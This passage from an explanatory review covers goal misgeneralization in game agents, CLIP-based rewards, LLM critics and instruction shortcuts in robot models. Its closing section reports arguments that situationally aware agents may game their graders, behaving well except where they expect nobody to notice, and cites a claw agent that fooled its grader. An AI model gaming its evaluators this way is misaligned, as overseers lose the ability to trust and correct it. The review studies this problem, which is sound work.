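p(a | goal) × [p(a | goal) / p(a)]^λ.

Suppose that with no goal, the policy walks on with probability 0.8 and digs with probability 0.2, and that the goal "dig" changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, so the policy still walks more often than it digs. With guidance at λ = 6, which the researchers used in some tests with text, the probability of digging rises above 0.99. In their experiments with video goals, guidance at λ = 3 made the agent collect two to three times as many items as an agent trained without it.

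Guidance only amplifies an effect that the goal already has on the policy. If the goal has no effect, the two scores are equal and the formula returns the same score for every λ. A CoinRun agent that ran to the right with or without the instruction "get the coin" would still do so however high the designers set λ.

Lifshitz and colleagues also report that goal misgeneralization is one of their agent's most common mistakes. When shown a video of someone punching a cow, the agent might run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch that. This example shows a possible drawback of pretrained representations. The researchers think MineCLIP's summaries help the agent do something similar when the exact target is missing, but the same tolerance for near matches is harmful when a cow is standing a little further away. The prompt was a video, so the example doesn't show an agent misinterpreting words.

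The researchers say the tendency decreases with more training data. When asked to look up and punch a tree for wood, a version trained on less data often looked up and punched the air, while a version trained on more data walked to a tree first. The first version might have lacked the skill to find a tree or treated looking up and punching as the whole task. The researchers did not measure the trend and recommend that others do.

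STEVE-1 often did better with a video of the goal than with a written instruction. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest that their converter may lose some of the text's meaning, and that text is inherently more ambiguous than a demonstration. The second suggestion complicates Starace's argument, since words may be less ambiguous than a reward but more ambiguous than a video.

Goal videos can also be ambiguous. When a video ended just after the agent hit a block, STEVE-1 avoided breaking the block, apparently because the video never showed it broken. Many of the clips that the researchers had automatically matched with text ended this way, so a written instruction could have led to the same error. The researchers fixed the problem by taking the goal from a slightly later moment.

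Instructions can also leave out some of what distinguishes two goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn and colleagues studied agents that received explicit information about some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no discernible reason. The researchers tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment determined which goal an agent pursued, as if those features were an unwritten part of the instruction.

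### The instruction as a running reward

Kim and colleagues also tried to make a constant instruction into something that changes during play. They used CLIP, the network trained on pairs of images and captions, to measure how well the current image o_t matches the instruction x:

r_t = cos(f(o_t), g(x)),

where f encodes the image, g encodes the text, and the cosine is larger when the two encodings point in more similar directions. The sentence stays the same, but the similarity should rise as the coin comes into view.

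The researchers added up the similarities over the rest of each expert run, R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T, and trained a policy to predict the expert's next action from the recent images and values of R_t. The policy is not trained to maximize similarity directly. In a new level, they started with a target total and subtracted each similarity from it as it arrived. They call the method ARP, for adaptive return-conditioned policy.

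Suppose the similarity is 0.2 per step when the coin is far away and 0.3 beside it. In training, R_t falls by 0.2 at most steps and by 0.3 only when the expert is about to touch the coin. If the agent passes a coin halfway through a new level, R_t again falls by 0.3, which indicates that a coin is near even though the end of the level is not. The policy sees four time steps at once, so it could detect the larger fall. But it could also ignore R_t, because the images alone were enough to predict the expert's moves in training.

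In the test, the researchers replaced the coin with a blue gem in a random place and changed the instruction to match. They divided each agent's success rate by that of an expert trained in the test levels. InstructRL scored 64%, ARP 77%, and a version of ARP with CLIP fine-tuned on the expert runs 79%. ARP also did better than InstructRL in the ordinary CoinRun test, where the coin is moved, and in two of the mazes.

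Kim and colleagues also tested agents with a picture of the goal instead of a written instruction. ARP with written instructions still did better in all three games than InstructRL with a picture of the goal from the test environment. A picture shows exactly what the target looks like, so ambiguous wording probably wasn't InstructRL's main problem. How the policy used the information seems to have mattered more.

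The scores are less informative about which goal the agents pursued. Some of InstructRL's 64% may come from gems that happened to be in its path. Kim and colleagues do not report the score of an agent that can't see the gem, or how many failed runs ended at the far right.

The same problem is more serious in a test called Maze III. Agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to reach a red diagonal line in a maze that also contained a yellow gem and a red straight line. InstructRL scored 21%, ARP 33%, and ARP with fine-tuned CLIP 38%. An agent that navigated as well as the expert but chose among the three objects at random would score 33%. ARP's higher score could therefore mean that it recognized the right object more often, or that it got lost less often and still chose more or less at random. To tell which, the researchers would need to count how often each agent reached each object.

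Another of their measurements is better evidence that ARP changes how the policy represents the situation. They compared the network's internal states in the last ten steps of successful and failed runs of the same CoinRun level. For InstructRL, 35% of these steps had a close match in the other run, compared with 6% for ARP with fine-tuned CLIP. So ARP's internal states differed more between approaching the coin and missing it, although this doesn't show that the difference caused its better scores.

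### How much of the gain comes from pretraining

Kim and colleagues tested how much pretraining contributed by replacing CLIP with a smaller network trained from scratch on the expert runs. Both versions had the same additional training on those runs. The scores are relative to the expert's.

| Game | Pretrained, training levels | Pretrained, test levels | From scratch, training levels | From scratch, test levels |
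|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 90% | 72% | 77% | 62% |
| Maze with cheese | 75% | 36% | 19% | 33% |
| Maze with yellow line | 64% | 41% | 23% | 38% |

The pretrained reward made the agent much better at the training mazes, where the cheese is in the usual corner and the proxy and the intended goal agree. In the test mazes, where the cheese is elsewhere, the improvement was under 4 points.

In CoinRun, the agent with the pretrained network scored about 10 points higher in the test than the agent without it (72.4 against 62.5), but it also scored higher in training (90.3 against 77.1). When the coin moved, the score fell by about 20% with the pretrained network and 19% without it, so pretraining seems to have improved play in general without making the agent less dependent on the proxy. The replacement network was also smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate pretraining.

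Fine-tuning CLIP on the expert runs raised the CoinRun test score from 63% to 72% while the training score stayed at about 90%, which better fits the hoped-for pattern. One part of the fine-tuning pushes the similarity to reflect how many steps remain in the task. The other part trains the network to predict the expert's action from two successive images and the instruction, which should make it ignore scenery.

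This success is a little surprising, because the expert runs were confounded too. The coin was always at the end of the level, so the number of steps left to reach either was the same, and fine-tuning could have taught CLIP to match "collect the coin" with the scenery at the far right. Kim and colleagues' result suggests that CLIP relied more on the coin than on the scenery, perhaps because it already had a usable concept of a coin. With longer fine-tuning or a weaker starting concept, the reward model could learn the proxy, and the agent could then learn it from the reward.

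In a robot simulation, the similarity reward from CLIP helped only when CLIP was fine-tuned. An arm learned from 100 demonstrations to lift a red cup that was always on one side of a line, and was then tested with the cup on the other side. A baseline agent that received no text succeeded in 20% of attempts. Adding the reward from frozen CLIP left the success rate about the same, while fine-tuning CLIP raised it to 51%. The researchers suspect that handling objects requires finer control than the games do. Some of the failures may therefore have happened because the arm reached for the cup and missed.

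Kim and colleagues also warn that CLIP's reward can be misleading when game images differ from the photographs CLIP learned from. CLIP is known to be sensitive to backgrounds and to writing, so its reward might be higher for a cup on a familiar table than for one on a new table, or as high for a sign with the word "coin" as for a coin. An agent that followed such a reward closely would go to the sign. The published results for the games don't show how often CLIP's reward made such errors.

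### A language model as critic

A language model can also judge an agent's behavior afterward. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried this in the cheese maze in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. As in the earlier experiments on that maze, they trained agents with the cheese placed in an upper-right region, whose size they varied, and tested them with the cheese anywhere in the maze. When the region is size 1, the cheese is always in the corner.

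Two thirds of the way through training, the researchers paused and sent examples of the mouse's runs to GPT-4 Turbo. They told the model that the mouse was supposed to get the cheese and asked how it might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries, the response included the problem that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in training. That's encouraging for designers who need help thinking of missing cases. But the responses also included other possible problems. One listed eight, including moving walls, larger mazes, new starting points and fake cheese, with the location of the cheese second. The researchers already knew about the confound, and they chose to follow up that suggestion and set the others aside.

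They then placed the cheese at random throughout the maze and recorded 158 runs by the partly trained mouse. They formed about 1,800 pairs from these runs and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the runs in each pair, again telling it the goal. Its choices depended somewhat on order, with the second run chosen in 56% of pairs and the first in 43%, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

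Next, they trained a reward model on the preferences. It gives a reward R to each step of a run, and the probability that the critic prefers run 1 to run 2 is

P = e^(ΣR₁) / (e^(ΣR₁) + e^(ΣR₂)),

where ΣR₁ and ΣR₂ are the total rewards of the two runs. If the totals are 2 and 0, for example, the probability is 0.88. On pairs held back from training, the reward model found only about half of the cases in which the critic clearly preferred one run. When it did choose a winner, it agreed with the critic at least 95% of the time.

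Finally, the mouse went back to its original mazes and finished training with the new reward. At region sizes 2 through 7 and 9, it did better in the test than a mouse trained only on the ordinary reward. The improvement was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. In every setting, the mouse still earned the maximum reward in its training mazes, so its remaining test failures probably don't reflect a general loss of skill.

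The failure at size 1 follows from how the method works. Suppose a share α of the training mazes would expose a mouse that seeks the corner. In each of these, such a mouse earns L less than a cheese-seeking mouse on the ordinary reward and P less on the learned one. If the learned reward has weight λ and the ordinary reward has weight 1 − λ, the corner-seeking mouse loses

α [λP + (1 − λ)L]

on average. The ordinary loss L may be small when the cheese is near the corner, because the mouse often runs into it anyway. If α is 5%, L is 1 and P is 5, the ordinary reward costs the corner-seeking mouse 0.05 per maze and the learned reward costs it 0.25, so the critic makes the same few mazes count five times as much. An equal mixture of the two costs it 0.15. This fits another of the researchers' results, in which an equal mixture gave no improvement for regions smaller than 4. At size 1, α is zero,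 and no reward for behaviour in those mazes can separate the two mice.

The critic's knowledge of the goal reached the mouse through examples that distinguished the cheese from the corner. Nait El Barj and Sautory say their method does not explicitly train the agent outside its usual mazes. That is correct for the mouse, but its reward model learned entirely from runs in mazes where the cheese had been moved. Somebody had to build those mazes, and the mouse's own training still had to include some mazes where the cheese was not in the corner.

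The method is meant for cases where designers can watch an agent in new situations but can't calculate the reward there or train on them directly. The maze only imitates that condition, because a simple program could have checked whether each run reached the cheese and produced similar preferences. The experiment did not compare GPT-4 Turbo with such a program or with human judges. It also seems to have used only one trained mouse of each kind per region size, so the differences between neighbouring sizes may be noise.

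GPT-4 Turbo was better at judging maze attempts than at solving mazes. It was shown 100 mazes with a path drawn through each, and half of the paths reached the cheese. It correctly judged whether the path succeeded in 77% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. When it tried to solve 50 mazes itself, it solved only 10%, and none that needed more than three moves. The researchers conclude that a model can supervise an agent at a task the model can't do itself. This is promising because designers will want to supervise agents that are more skilled than the models available to judge them.

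The critic had an easier task than most critics would. It received the maze as a grid of numbers in which 10 marked the cheese, so it didn't have to recognize cheese in an image, and its prompt defined success exactly. It still misjudged nearly a quarter of the paths. Random mistakes mostly add noise, which averaging over many pairs can reduce, but consistent mistakes are more dangerous because the reward model can learn them. If the critic tended to approve runs that ended in the upper right, the new reward would strengthen the proxy the researchers wanted to remove.

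## Why do large robot models still disregard their instructions?

A robot asked to put a plate on a cabinet has to know what a plate is, find it in the camera image and move its arm there. Developers of vision-language-action models expect pretraining to supply the first two abilities. They start with a backbone, a pretrained network that can already answer questions about images, and train it further on robot demonstrations. In a demonstration, a person steers the robot through a task while the system records images and movements, and someone labels the recording with an instruction.

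RT-2, a 2023 model from Google DeepMind, represented movements as tokens, so its backbone could predict movements the same way it predicted words. Its developers trained it on robot data together with questions and captions about ordinary images. *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025) credits the RT-2 team with adopting this method, called co-training, first.

Most newer models, including Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T series, pair the backbone with a second network called an action expert, which uses the backbone's features to produce movements by flow matching. It starts with random numbers and repeatedly changes them in a direction it calculates, called the velocity, until they form a short sequence of movements.

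Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that the action expert usually starts from random weights, even though the backbone is pretrained. It then trains on far more images than instructions, because a 200-frame demonstration contains 200 images and 200 actions but only one instruction. Training the two networks together can also damage the backbone's features, as fine-tuning did in image networks.

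### Pretraining and unfamiliar instructions

Web data do help robots understand new instructions. *π0.5* (2025) compares the full model with a version trained without web data. The difference was not statistically significant in one test of general task performance, but the version without web data was significantly worse at following instructions about kinds of objects missing from its robot training. The developers conjecture that web data give the model broad knowledge of physical objects, which lets it connect an unfamiliar name with the right object.

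*InstructVLA* (2025) reports a similar gain for OpenVLA, an older open model. Adding image-and-text data to its training raised its average score on free-form instructions from 14.2 to 23.9. When GPT-4o also translated each instruction into simple commands, the score rose to 35.6, so part of the remaining problem was understanding the request rather than moving the arm.

The *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) describes co-training in a model with a backbone and an action expert. Robot data train both networks, image-and-text data train only the backbone, and training minimizes the sum of the two losses. The action expert therefore learns only from robot demonstrations, even though it can draw on a backbone trained on much more data.

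Every version in these comparisons started with a pretrained backbone, so the comparisons measure the benefit of further web data rather than of pretraining as a whole. They also test whether a robot understands new words, but not whether it would act on them in a scene where it usually does something else.

### How much training can reward the use of an instruction

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, give a bound that shows when a policy can ignore its instruction at no cost. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then

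I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known, and H(ℓ | a, v) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known too. Their difference is the information the action and instruction share beyond what the image provides. Since uncertainty cannot be negative, this difference cannot exceed H(ℓ | v).

The same quantity equals H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ), which measures how much better the best possible policy can predict the demonstrated actions if it uses the instruction. The bound therefore limits how much a policy can lose in training by ignoring what it is told:

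- If a scene always comes with the same task, H(ℓ | v) = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits.
- If one task accounts for 95% of the demonstrations in a scene and another for 5%, H(ℓ | v) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.
- If two tasks are equally common, H(ℓ | v) = 1 bit.

If each training scene has only one task, a policy can succeed by inferring the task from the scene and ignoring the instruction, just as an agent in CoinRun can succeed by running to the end of the level and ignoring the coin. If a scene has two tasks split 95/5, a policy that always does the common one is still right 95% of the time.

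Even the equal split may put less pressure on the model to use the instruction than the 1-bit figure implies, because later images can reveal the task. An image of the arm halfway to the plate, for example, shows which task is under way. If the arm's direction reveals the task after 10 of 100 frames, the instruction adds at most 1 bit in each of those 10 frames and nothing in the other 90, for an average of at most 0.1 bits per frame.

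A bound of zero does not prove that a policy ignores language, since pretraining could still have taught it to use the instruction. But an action expert that starts from random weights has no such learned behavior to preserve.

To test how well a robot could perform without instructions, Lian and colleagues trained a model on images alone and compared its success with that of a normal version.

| Test | Images only | Images and instructions |
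|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 household tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In LIBERO Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so a robot that picked a task at random would be right 10% of the time. The model trained on images alone scored almost exactly 10%. In the other tests, the scene usually reveals the task, so a high score on them doesn't show that a robot follows instructions.

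These results show only that the normal models could have ignored their instructions, not that they did. Another of the tests suggests that the instructions did matter. Lian and colleagues trained models on two large collections of real robot recordings, then tested them in a simulator that looked different. The model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the baseline with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of trials.

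### Why a million demonstrations may not help

Robot datasets are often large because they combine many small ones. Open X-Embodiment contains more than a million episodes from different laboratories, each with its own robots, cameras and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that these sub-datasets vary little internally and overlap little with one another. When they asked three models trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different sub-dataset.

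They measure the problem with the normalized mutual information between a relevant factor u, such as the task, and an irrelevant one v, such as the camera position:

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

Suppose two equally large sub-datasets have no tasks or camera positions in common, and the two factors vary independently within each. Knowing the camera position then reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from, which is worth exactly 1 bit about the task. The entropy of each factor is 1 bit for the choice of sub-dataset plus the average entropy within the two. If C is the sum of all four entropies within the sub-datasets, this gives

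Ī = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (4 + C).

With one task and one camera position in each sub-dataset, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the camera position determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common camera positions in each, C is 8 and Ī falls to 0.33. A robot would then need to use the instruction to choose among the four tasks recorded from a given camera position. But unless the sub-datasets overlapped, the position would still rule out the four tasks in the other sub-dataset, so asking for one of them could still produce the wrong behaviour.

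More variety in the training data can make the problem worse. Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions in a simulated dataset from two to ten but gave each task its own position. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, fell to zero on new combinations of tasks and camera positions, because each position in the dataset again identified a single task.

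### When the instruction triggers the wrong movement

A robot can also respond to its instruction and still do the wrong thing. If all the demonstrations of "pick up the soup" follow nearly the same path, the words are enough to predict the path, and the policy doesn't need to check where the soup is. The corresponding bound is

I(a; v | ℓ) = H(a | ℓ) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(a | ℓ),

where a now stands for the choice of path. When each instruction has only one path, the right-hand side is zero.

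Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this an instruction shortcut in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, and contrast it with a scene shortcut, in which the robot does the scene's usual task despite a new instruction. To tell the two apart, they kept scenes from LIBERO unchanged, asked for a different object in each one, and recorded where the gripper first closed. The requested object was not where it had been when the robot learned to pick it up, so the two shortcuts led to different locations.

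Three of the six models, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA, ignored the new instruction and went to the location of the scene's original task. The other three responded to it, but π0 and π0-FAST, and usually π0.5, went to where the newly requested object had been in training.

The researchers also used the Position test from LIBERO-PRO, which swaps the positions of the requested object and another object but leaves the instruction unchanged. Five of the models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object used to be. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

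The instruction affects π0.5's movements through two routes. In the first, the object's name affects how the backbone processes the image, and the action expert then reads the image features. In the second, the action expert reads the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately and compared the results using a stricter count, which left out trials where the moved object stood in another task's usual place. The robot reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials with neither route blocked, 0 with the image route blocked, and 64 with the direct route blocked.

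So the model had some ability to find the object, but the direct route sent the arm to the familiar place. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. The training data had included no case in which the two routes led to different places.

### Proxy goals, routines and failures of skill

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, tested the robot model π0.5 in 381 trials with changed scenes or instructions. In 69% of them, the robot did the original task, another task from its training or a mixture of the two. In 27% it did what the change required, or nearly so, and in only 4% it failed to move coherently. Excluding trials where the familiar behaviour was still valid, the robot fell back on familiar behaviour in 87% of the remaining 291. Incompetence is therefore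 a poor explanation for most of these errors.

A memorized routine is harder to rule out, because a robot replaying a stored movement can look as purposeful as one pursuing the wrong goal. But a stored movement should miss if the object has moved a little. When Chen and colleagues shifted the target by 10 cm, the robot followed it. They then both swapped and shifted two objects, and in all nine trials the robot tracked the object that stood in the target's old position, even though the instruction named the other one. "Reach for whatever stands in the usual place" describes this behavior better than "repeat the usual movement", much as the permeable wall showed that "go right" was the better description in CoinRun. However, nine trials is a small sample, and a routine with a visual correction at the end might produce the same result.

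The evidence is less clear in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). In a simulated coffee task, the instruction specified which of two objects a robot should grasp, either by position (top or bottom) or by colour (red or blue). The researchers used new combinations of instructions and layouts, but only objects and locations that had appeared in training. A robot choosing at random would pick the right object half the time.

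| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6 grasped the wrong object in 95% of trials with a colour instruction, which random mistakes can't explain. In training, "red" was paired with a downward movement, but in these trials the red object was at the top. The model appears to have learned that "red" means "move down". It could have stored a movement or learned the proxy goal of reaching the lower object, and the test can't distinguish the two because the objects were always in familiar places.

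Being-H0.5 tended to grasp the top object regardless of the instruction. π0.5 often stopped early, possibly because the instruction and the image prompted opposite movements that cancelled out. Stopping achieves neither goal, so it looks more like a capability failure than proxy-goal learning.

The same study found a shortcut based on the order of steps. Robots learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. When the instruction asked for fries and then a drink, they tended to start with the burger, as every training sequence had. In another test, the scene started with only one burger, while training scenes had started with more. The robots went straight to the fries, because in training a single remaining burger had meant that the first step was done.

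Similar errors occur when a single word of the instruction changes. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a robot that had learned to put a named fruit on a plate. When the instruction instead named another fruit in the same scene, the robot still reached for the original one in all 10 episodes. Its movements stayed competent and directed, which fits a proxy goal or a routine better than a failure of skill.

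*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) argues that this problem will arise in ordinary use, since nobody can anticipate every task a robot's owner will want. Its LIBERO-CF benchmark gives the robot alternative instructions that are feasible in familiar scenes. When Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 on it, the robot reached for the requested object first in only 17.7% of trials.

### Some backbones resist shortcuts better than others

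*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on the same demonstrations failed in different ways, so the data alone doesn't determine which shortcut a robot learns. The researchers trained several models on two LIBERO tasks, each recorded from its own camera position, and then tested each task from the other position. They counted how often the gripper went to the bowl that matched the camera position instead of the instruction.

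With the largest difference between camera positions, π0 made this error in 99% of trials and π0.5 in 100%. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did. When the researchers replaced SmolVLA's backbone with the previous version of the same network, the error rate rose to 45%, though it varied widely between training runs. A backbone from the Qwen family also led to a high error rate despite having the best average score on general image-and-text benchmarks, so a more knowledgeable backbone did not guarantee that the robot followed its instructions.

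SmolVLA never followed the misleading cue in the swapped trials, but it completed the requested task in only 10% of them, compared with 62% from the familiar camera positions. Its errors seem to come from a lack of capability, whereas π0 seems to have competently pursued the wrong task when it failed.

The researchers also measured which cue the model's internal state resembled before the arm had moved. Let h be the average state of the action tokens in a swapped trial, c_task their average state in training for the requested task, and c_cue the average for the task that matched the camera position. The action margin is

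m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

The margin is −1 if the model's internal state matches the requested task and +1 if it matches the misleading cue. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, a higher margin went with more shortcut errors (a rank correlation of 0.83). Blocking parts of the network showed that the image pushed the state towards the cue in early layers. The instruction pushed it back in later layers in SmolVLA, but this correction was weak or absent in π0.

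### Adding demonstrations that separate the cues

The most direct remedy is to add disambiguating examples, which don't have to include the exact combinations the robot gets wrong. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on a real robot with two cameras, each paired with its own object and instruction. In tests with the pairings swapped, the robot succeeded 20% of the time and had a shortcut score of 0.6, where 0 means it never did the task associated with the camera. They then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras. Success rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to 0.

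The new demonstrations never showed either original object from the other camera, but they gave each camera a second possible instruction. This raised H(ℓ | v) above zero and made the words useful to the robot. Generating artificial images of the original demonstrations from the other camera also helped, yielding 55% success and a shortcut score of 0.15.

Correcting an instruction shortcut requires a different kind of example, in which the same words call for different movements. Chen and colleagues created these by mirroring simulated scenes, replaying the mirrored movements and keeping the attempts that worked. They also trained the model on each demonstration and its mirrored counterpart in the same update. With both changes, π0.5's average success rate after two objects swapped places rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, success with objects in unseen positions rose from 3 of 40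 attempts to 35 of 40, with the same number of training demonstrations.

One of their constructions mirrored some scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the most prominent objects in similar parts of the image. The robot then had to learn two different movements for what looked like the same scene, and its success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. A disambiguating example has to contain a difference that the robot can perceive.

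### Changing how the model learns

Other researchers have tried to get more use out of the instruction without collecting new demonstrations. LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues, inserts 64 trainable tokens between the backbone and the action expert. If these tokens come before the instruction, they can depend only on the image, and if they come after it, they can depend on both. The model trains in both arrangements, with an additional objective based on

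log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

This measures how much the action helps identify the instruction beyond what the image reveals. In a scene where one task appears 95% of the time and another 5%, an action that fully identifies the instruction adds 0.07 bits for the common task and 4.3 bits for the rare one, so the objective gives more weight to the cases where the instruction matters most. But its average can't exceed H(ℓ | v), so it gives no reward in a scene that only ever had one task. The implementation matches the formula only loosely, because the tokens that stand in for the action in this term depend on the image alone.

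LangForce raised average success on four tasks in the simulator SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. None of these tasks pairs a familiar scene with an unusual instruction, so the gain doesn't show that the robot stopped taking shortcuts. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared LangForce with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a harder test, and the results were mixed. When the instruction named a different object in the Spatial scenes, LangForce succeeded in 48% of trials and π0.5 in 1%. When objects changed places in the Goal scenes, LangForce succeeded in 4% and π0.5 in 38%.

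The objective could contribute to this trade-off, although the models differ in other ways. The word "soup" can be inferred just as well from a movement to the soup's usual place as from a movement to the soup itself. Rewarding the connection between words and movements can therefore weaken a scene shortcut while strengthening an instruction shortcut.

Xu and colleagues' own method, action-expert pretraining, deals with the action expert's random start. In the first stage, the action expert learns from images and movements without any instructions, while the backbone stays frozen. The researchers then add new layers that bring in the instruction and train the whole model. This may seem to invite the very shortcut they want to avoid, but the idea is to learn which movements are possible in a scene before learning which one the instruction asks for. They write this as

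π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π^p(a | v) × L(ℓ | v, a),

where π^p is what the image suggests and L is how well an action fits the instruction. If the image favours the common task by 95 to 5 but the instruction fits the rare one 99 times better, the robot chooses the rare task with probability (0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.84. If the image gives the requested task no probability at all, no instruction can rescue it.

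In a simulated pick-and-place test, adding the first stage to the same model raised success with unseen objects from 56% to 84%. On LIBERO-PRO, the method averaged 27%, compared with 11% for π0.5 and 14% for LangForce. In a later retest by Zhang and colleagues, it did only slightly better than π0.5 when the instruction changed (30.9% against 29.6%) and much worse when objects moved (18.8% against 31.7%).

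The two studies report different results even for π0.5, which almost never succeeded with changed instructions in Xu and colleagues' test. Before using LIBERO-PRO, Chen and colleagues had to correct how it delivers instructions to the robot, so differences in set-up may explain some of the discrepancy.

Task scrubbing, a method from Gerigk and colleagues, makes the misleading visual cue harder to use. Training teaches a small classifier to identify the task from the image features, while adjusting those features to make the classifier fail. Because the classifier and the features keep changing in response to each other, the action expert never gets a stable visual signal for the task. The instruction remains stable, so it is easier to learn from.

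Scrubbing cut π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success in swapped trials from 0% to 48%, while barely changing its success in familiar trials. For π0.5, scrubbing worked in only two of three training runs, and average success in familiar trials fell from 66% to 45%. The researchers chose the strength of scrubbing partly by the model's success in swapped trials, so designers would need to know the misleading cue and have a way to test it. All the experiments used only two tasks.

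Making π0 attend less to the image raised the instruction's share of influence on its internal state above 90%, but the model still followed the misleading cue in 68% of swapped trials. How strongly an instruction affects a model's internal state is therefore not a reliable measure of whether the model will obey it.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* describes DILL, a method that trains a policy to ignore irrelevant aspects of the image. One encoder learns to produce similar features for the same recording when the camera or background changes, and another learns to capture the camera and background. The policy learns to predict the first encoder's features for the next moments and uses these predictions to choose its actions. Training also discourages the policy from keeping information about the camera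 and background.

DILL averaged 69.1% on the parts of LIBERO-Plus that change the camera, lighting, background or image noise. The next best model scored 57.7%, and the same policy trained on similarly altered images without DILL's new objective scored 38.2%. All of these changes are irrelevant to the task, so the scores don't show which goal the robot would pursue.

The DILL researchers tested that separately by training with each group of tasks tied to a range of camera positions, then swapping the ranges. DILL raised success from 0 to 58% and cut the shortcut score from 0.73 to 0.05. Predicting ordinary future features left success at zero and the shortcut score at 0.65, so prediction alone was not enough. On a real robot, a version that used present features instead of future ones followed swapped instructions about as well as the full method (83.3% against 80.2%). Instruction-following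 therefore seems to improve mainly because the method removes the camera cue. The method covers only visual cues that the designers know how to vary, and the researchers acknowledge that object layouts can mislead a policy in other ways.

### Finding skills the robot already has

Zhang and colleagues corrected some of π0.5's errors without any further training. Their method, pathway-separated guidance, calculates the velocity v in the normal way and again with each route from the instruction blocked. The differences show how much each route contributes. The robot then moves according to

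v_new = v + 5v_g − v_d,

where v_g is the contribution of the route through the image and v_d that of the direct route. On the Position test with LIBERO's Object tasks, this raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

STEVE-1's guidance strengthened the effect of the whole goal, but a similar method for robots can backfire because it amplifies both routes from instruction to action, including the one that leads to the object's old place. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 reached a moved can of soup 21 times out of 50 without the method and only 5 times with it. With the method, the robot mostly went to the butter that now stood where the soup had been.

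Separating the routes also helps diagnose the failures. When the soup or the butter was moved, π0.5's attention still located it by name, and guidance helped the arm reach it. The robot therefore had the necessary skill but normally failed to use it. For the barbecue sauce, π0.5 did not match the name to the right object in the image, and guidance made no difference. The robot probably could not find the sauce, even though the mistake looked the same from the outside.

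## Why might a more knowledgeable agent aim to please its evaluator?

In most of the cases so far, the reward was correct and the proxy was something in the scene, such as the end of a level or an object's usual place. When designers can't write the reward as a formula, they rely on a person or another model to grade the agent, and graders make mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, misjudged nearly a quarter of the maze paths. The agent may then learn the evaluator proxy, the goal of getting a good grade. Pretraining and better world models could make this more likely, because the agent would know more about its grader.

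The argument has four premises:

1. An agent that knows enough about its grader can predict what the grader will approve of.
2. Doing what the grader approves of earns at least as much reward as pursuing the intended goal, and more wherever the grader makes predictable mistakes.
3. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward.
4. The agent keeps seeking approval in new situations, including those where the grader approves of the wrong thing.

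Ngo and colleagues, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect capable models to learn about their graders because the knowledge helps them do their tasks. For example, a model that follows requests does better if it knows what people usually want from such systems. They call a model's ability to apply knowledge about itself and its circumstances situational awareness, a term from Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay on training AI without specific countermeasures. Situational awareness comes in degrees and doesn't imply consciousness. A model with a high degree of it would know which behaviour its supervisors are looking for and how they probably trained it. It could then behave well most of the time and exploit the grader's mistakes only where it expected nobody to notice.

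An agent can also exploit a grader it knows nothing about. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rewarded an agent for grabbing a ball with a claw. The agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. It found this trick by trial and error, but an agent that understood its grader could work out others.

### An honest reporter and a simulator of the judge

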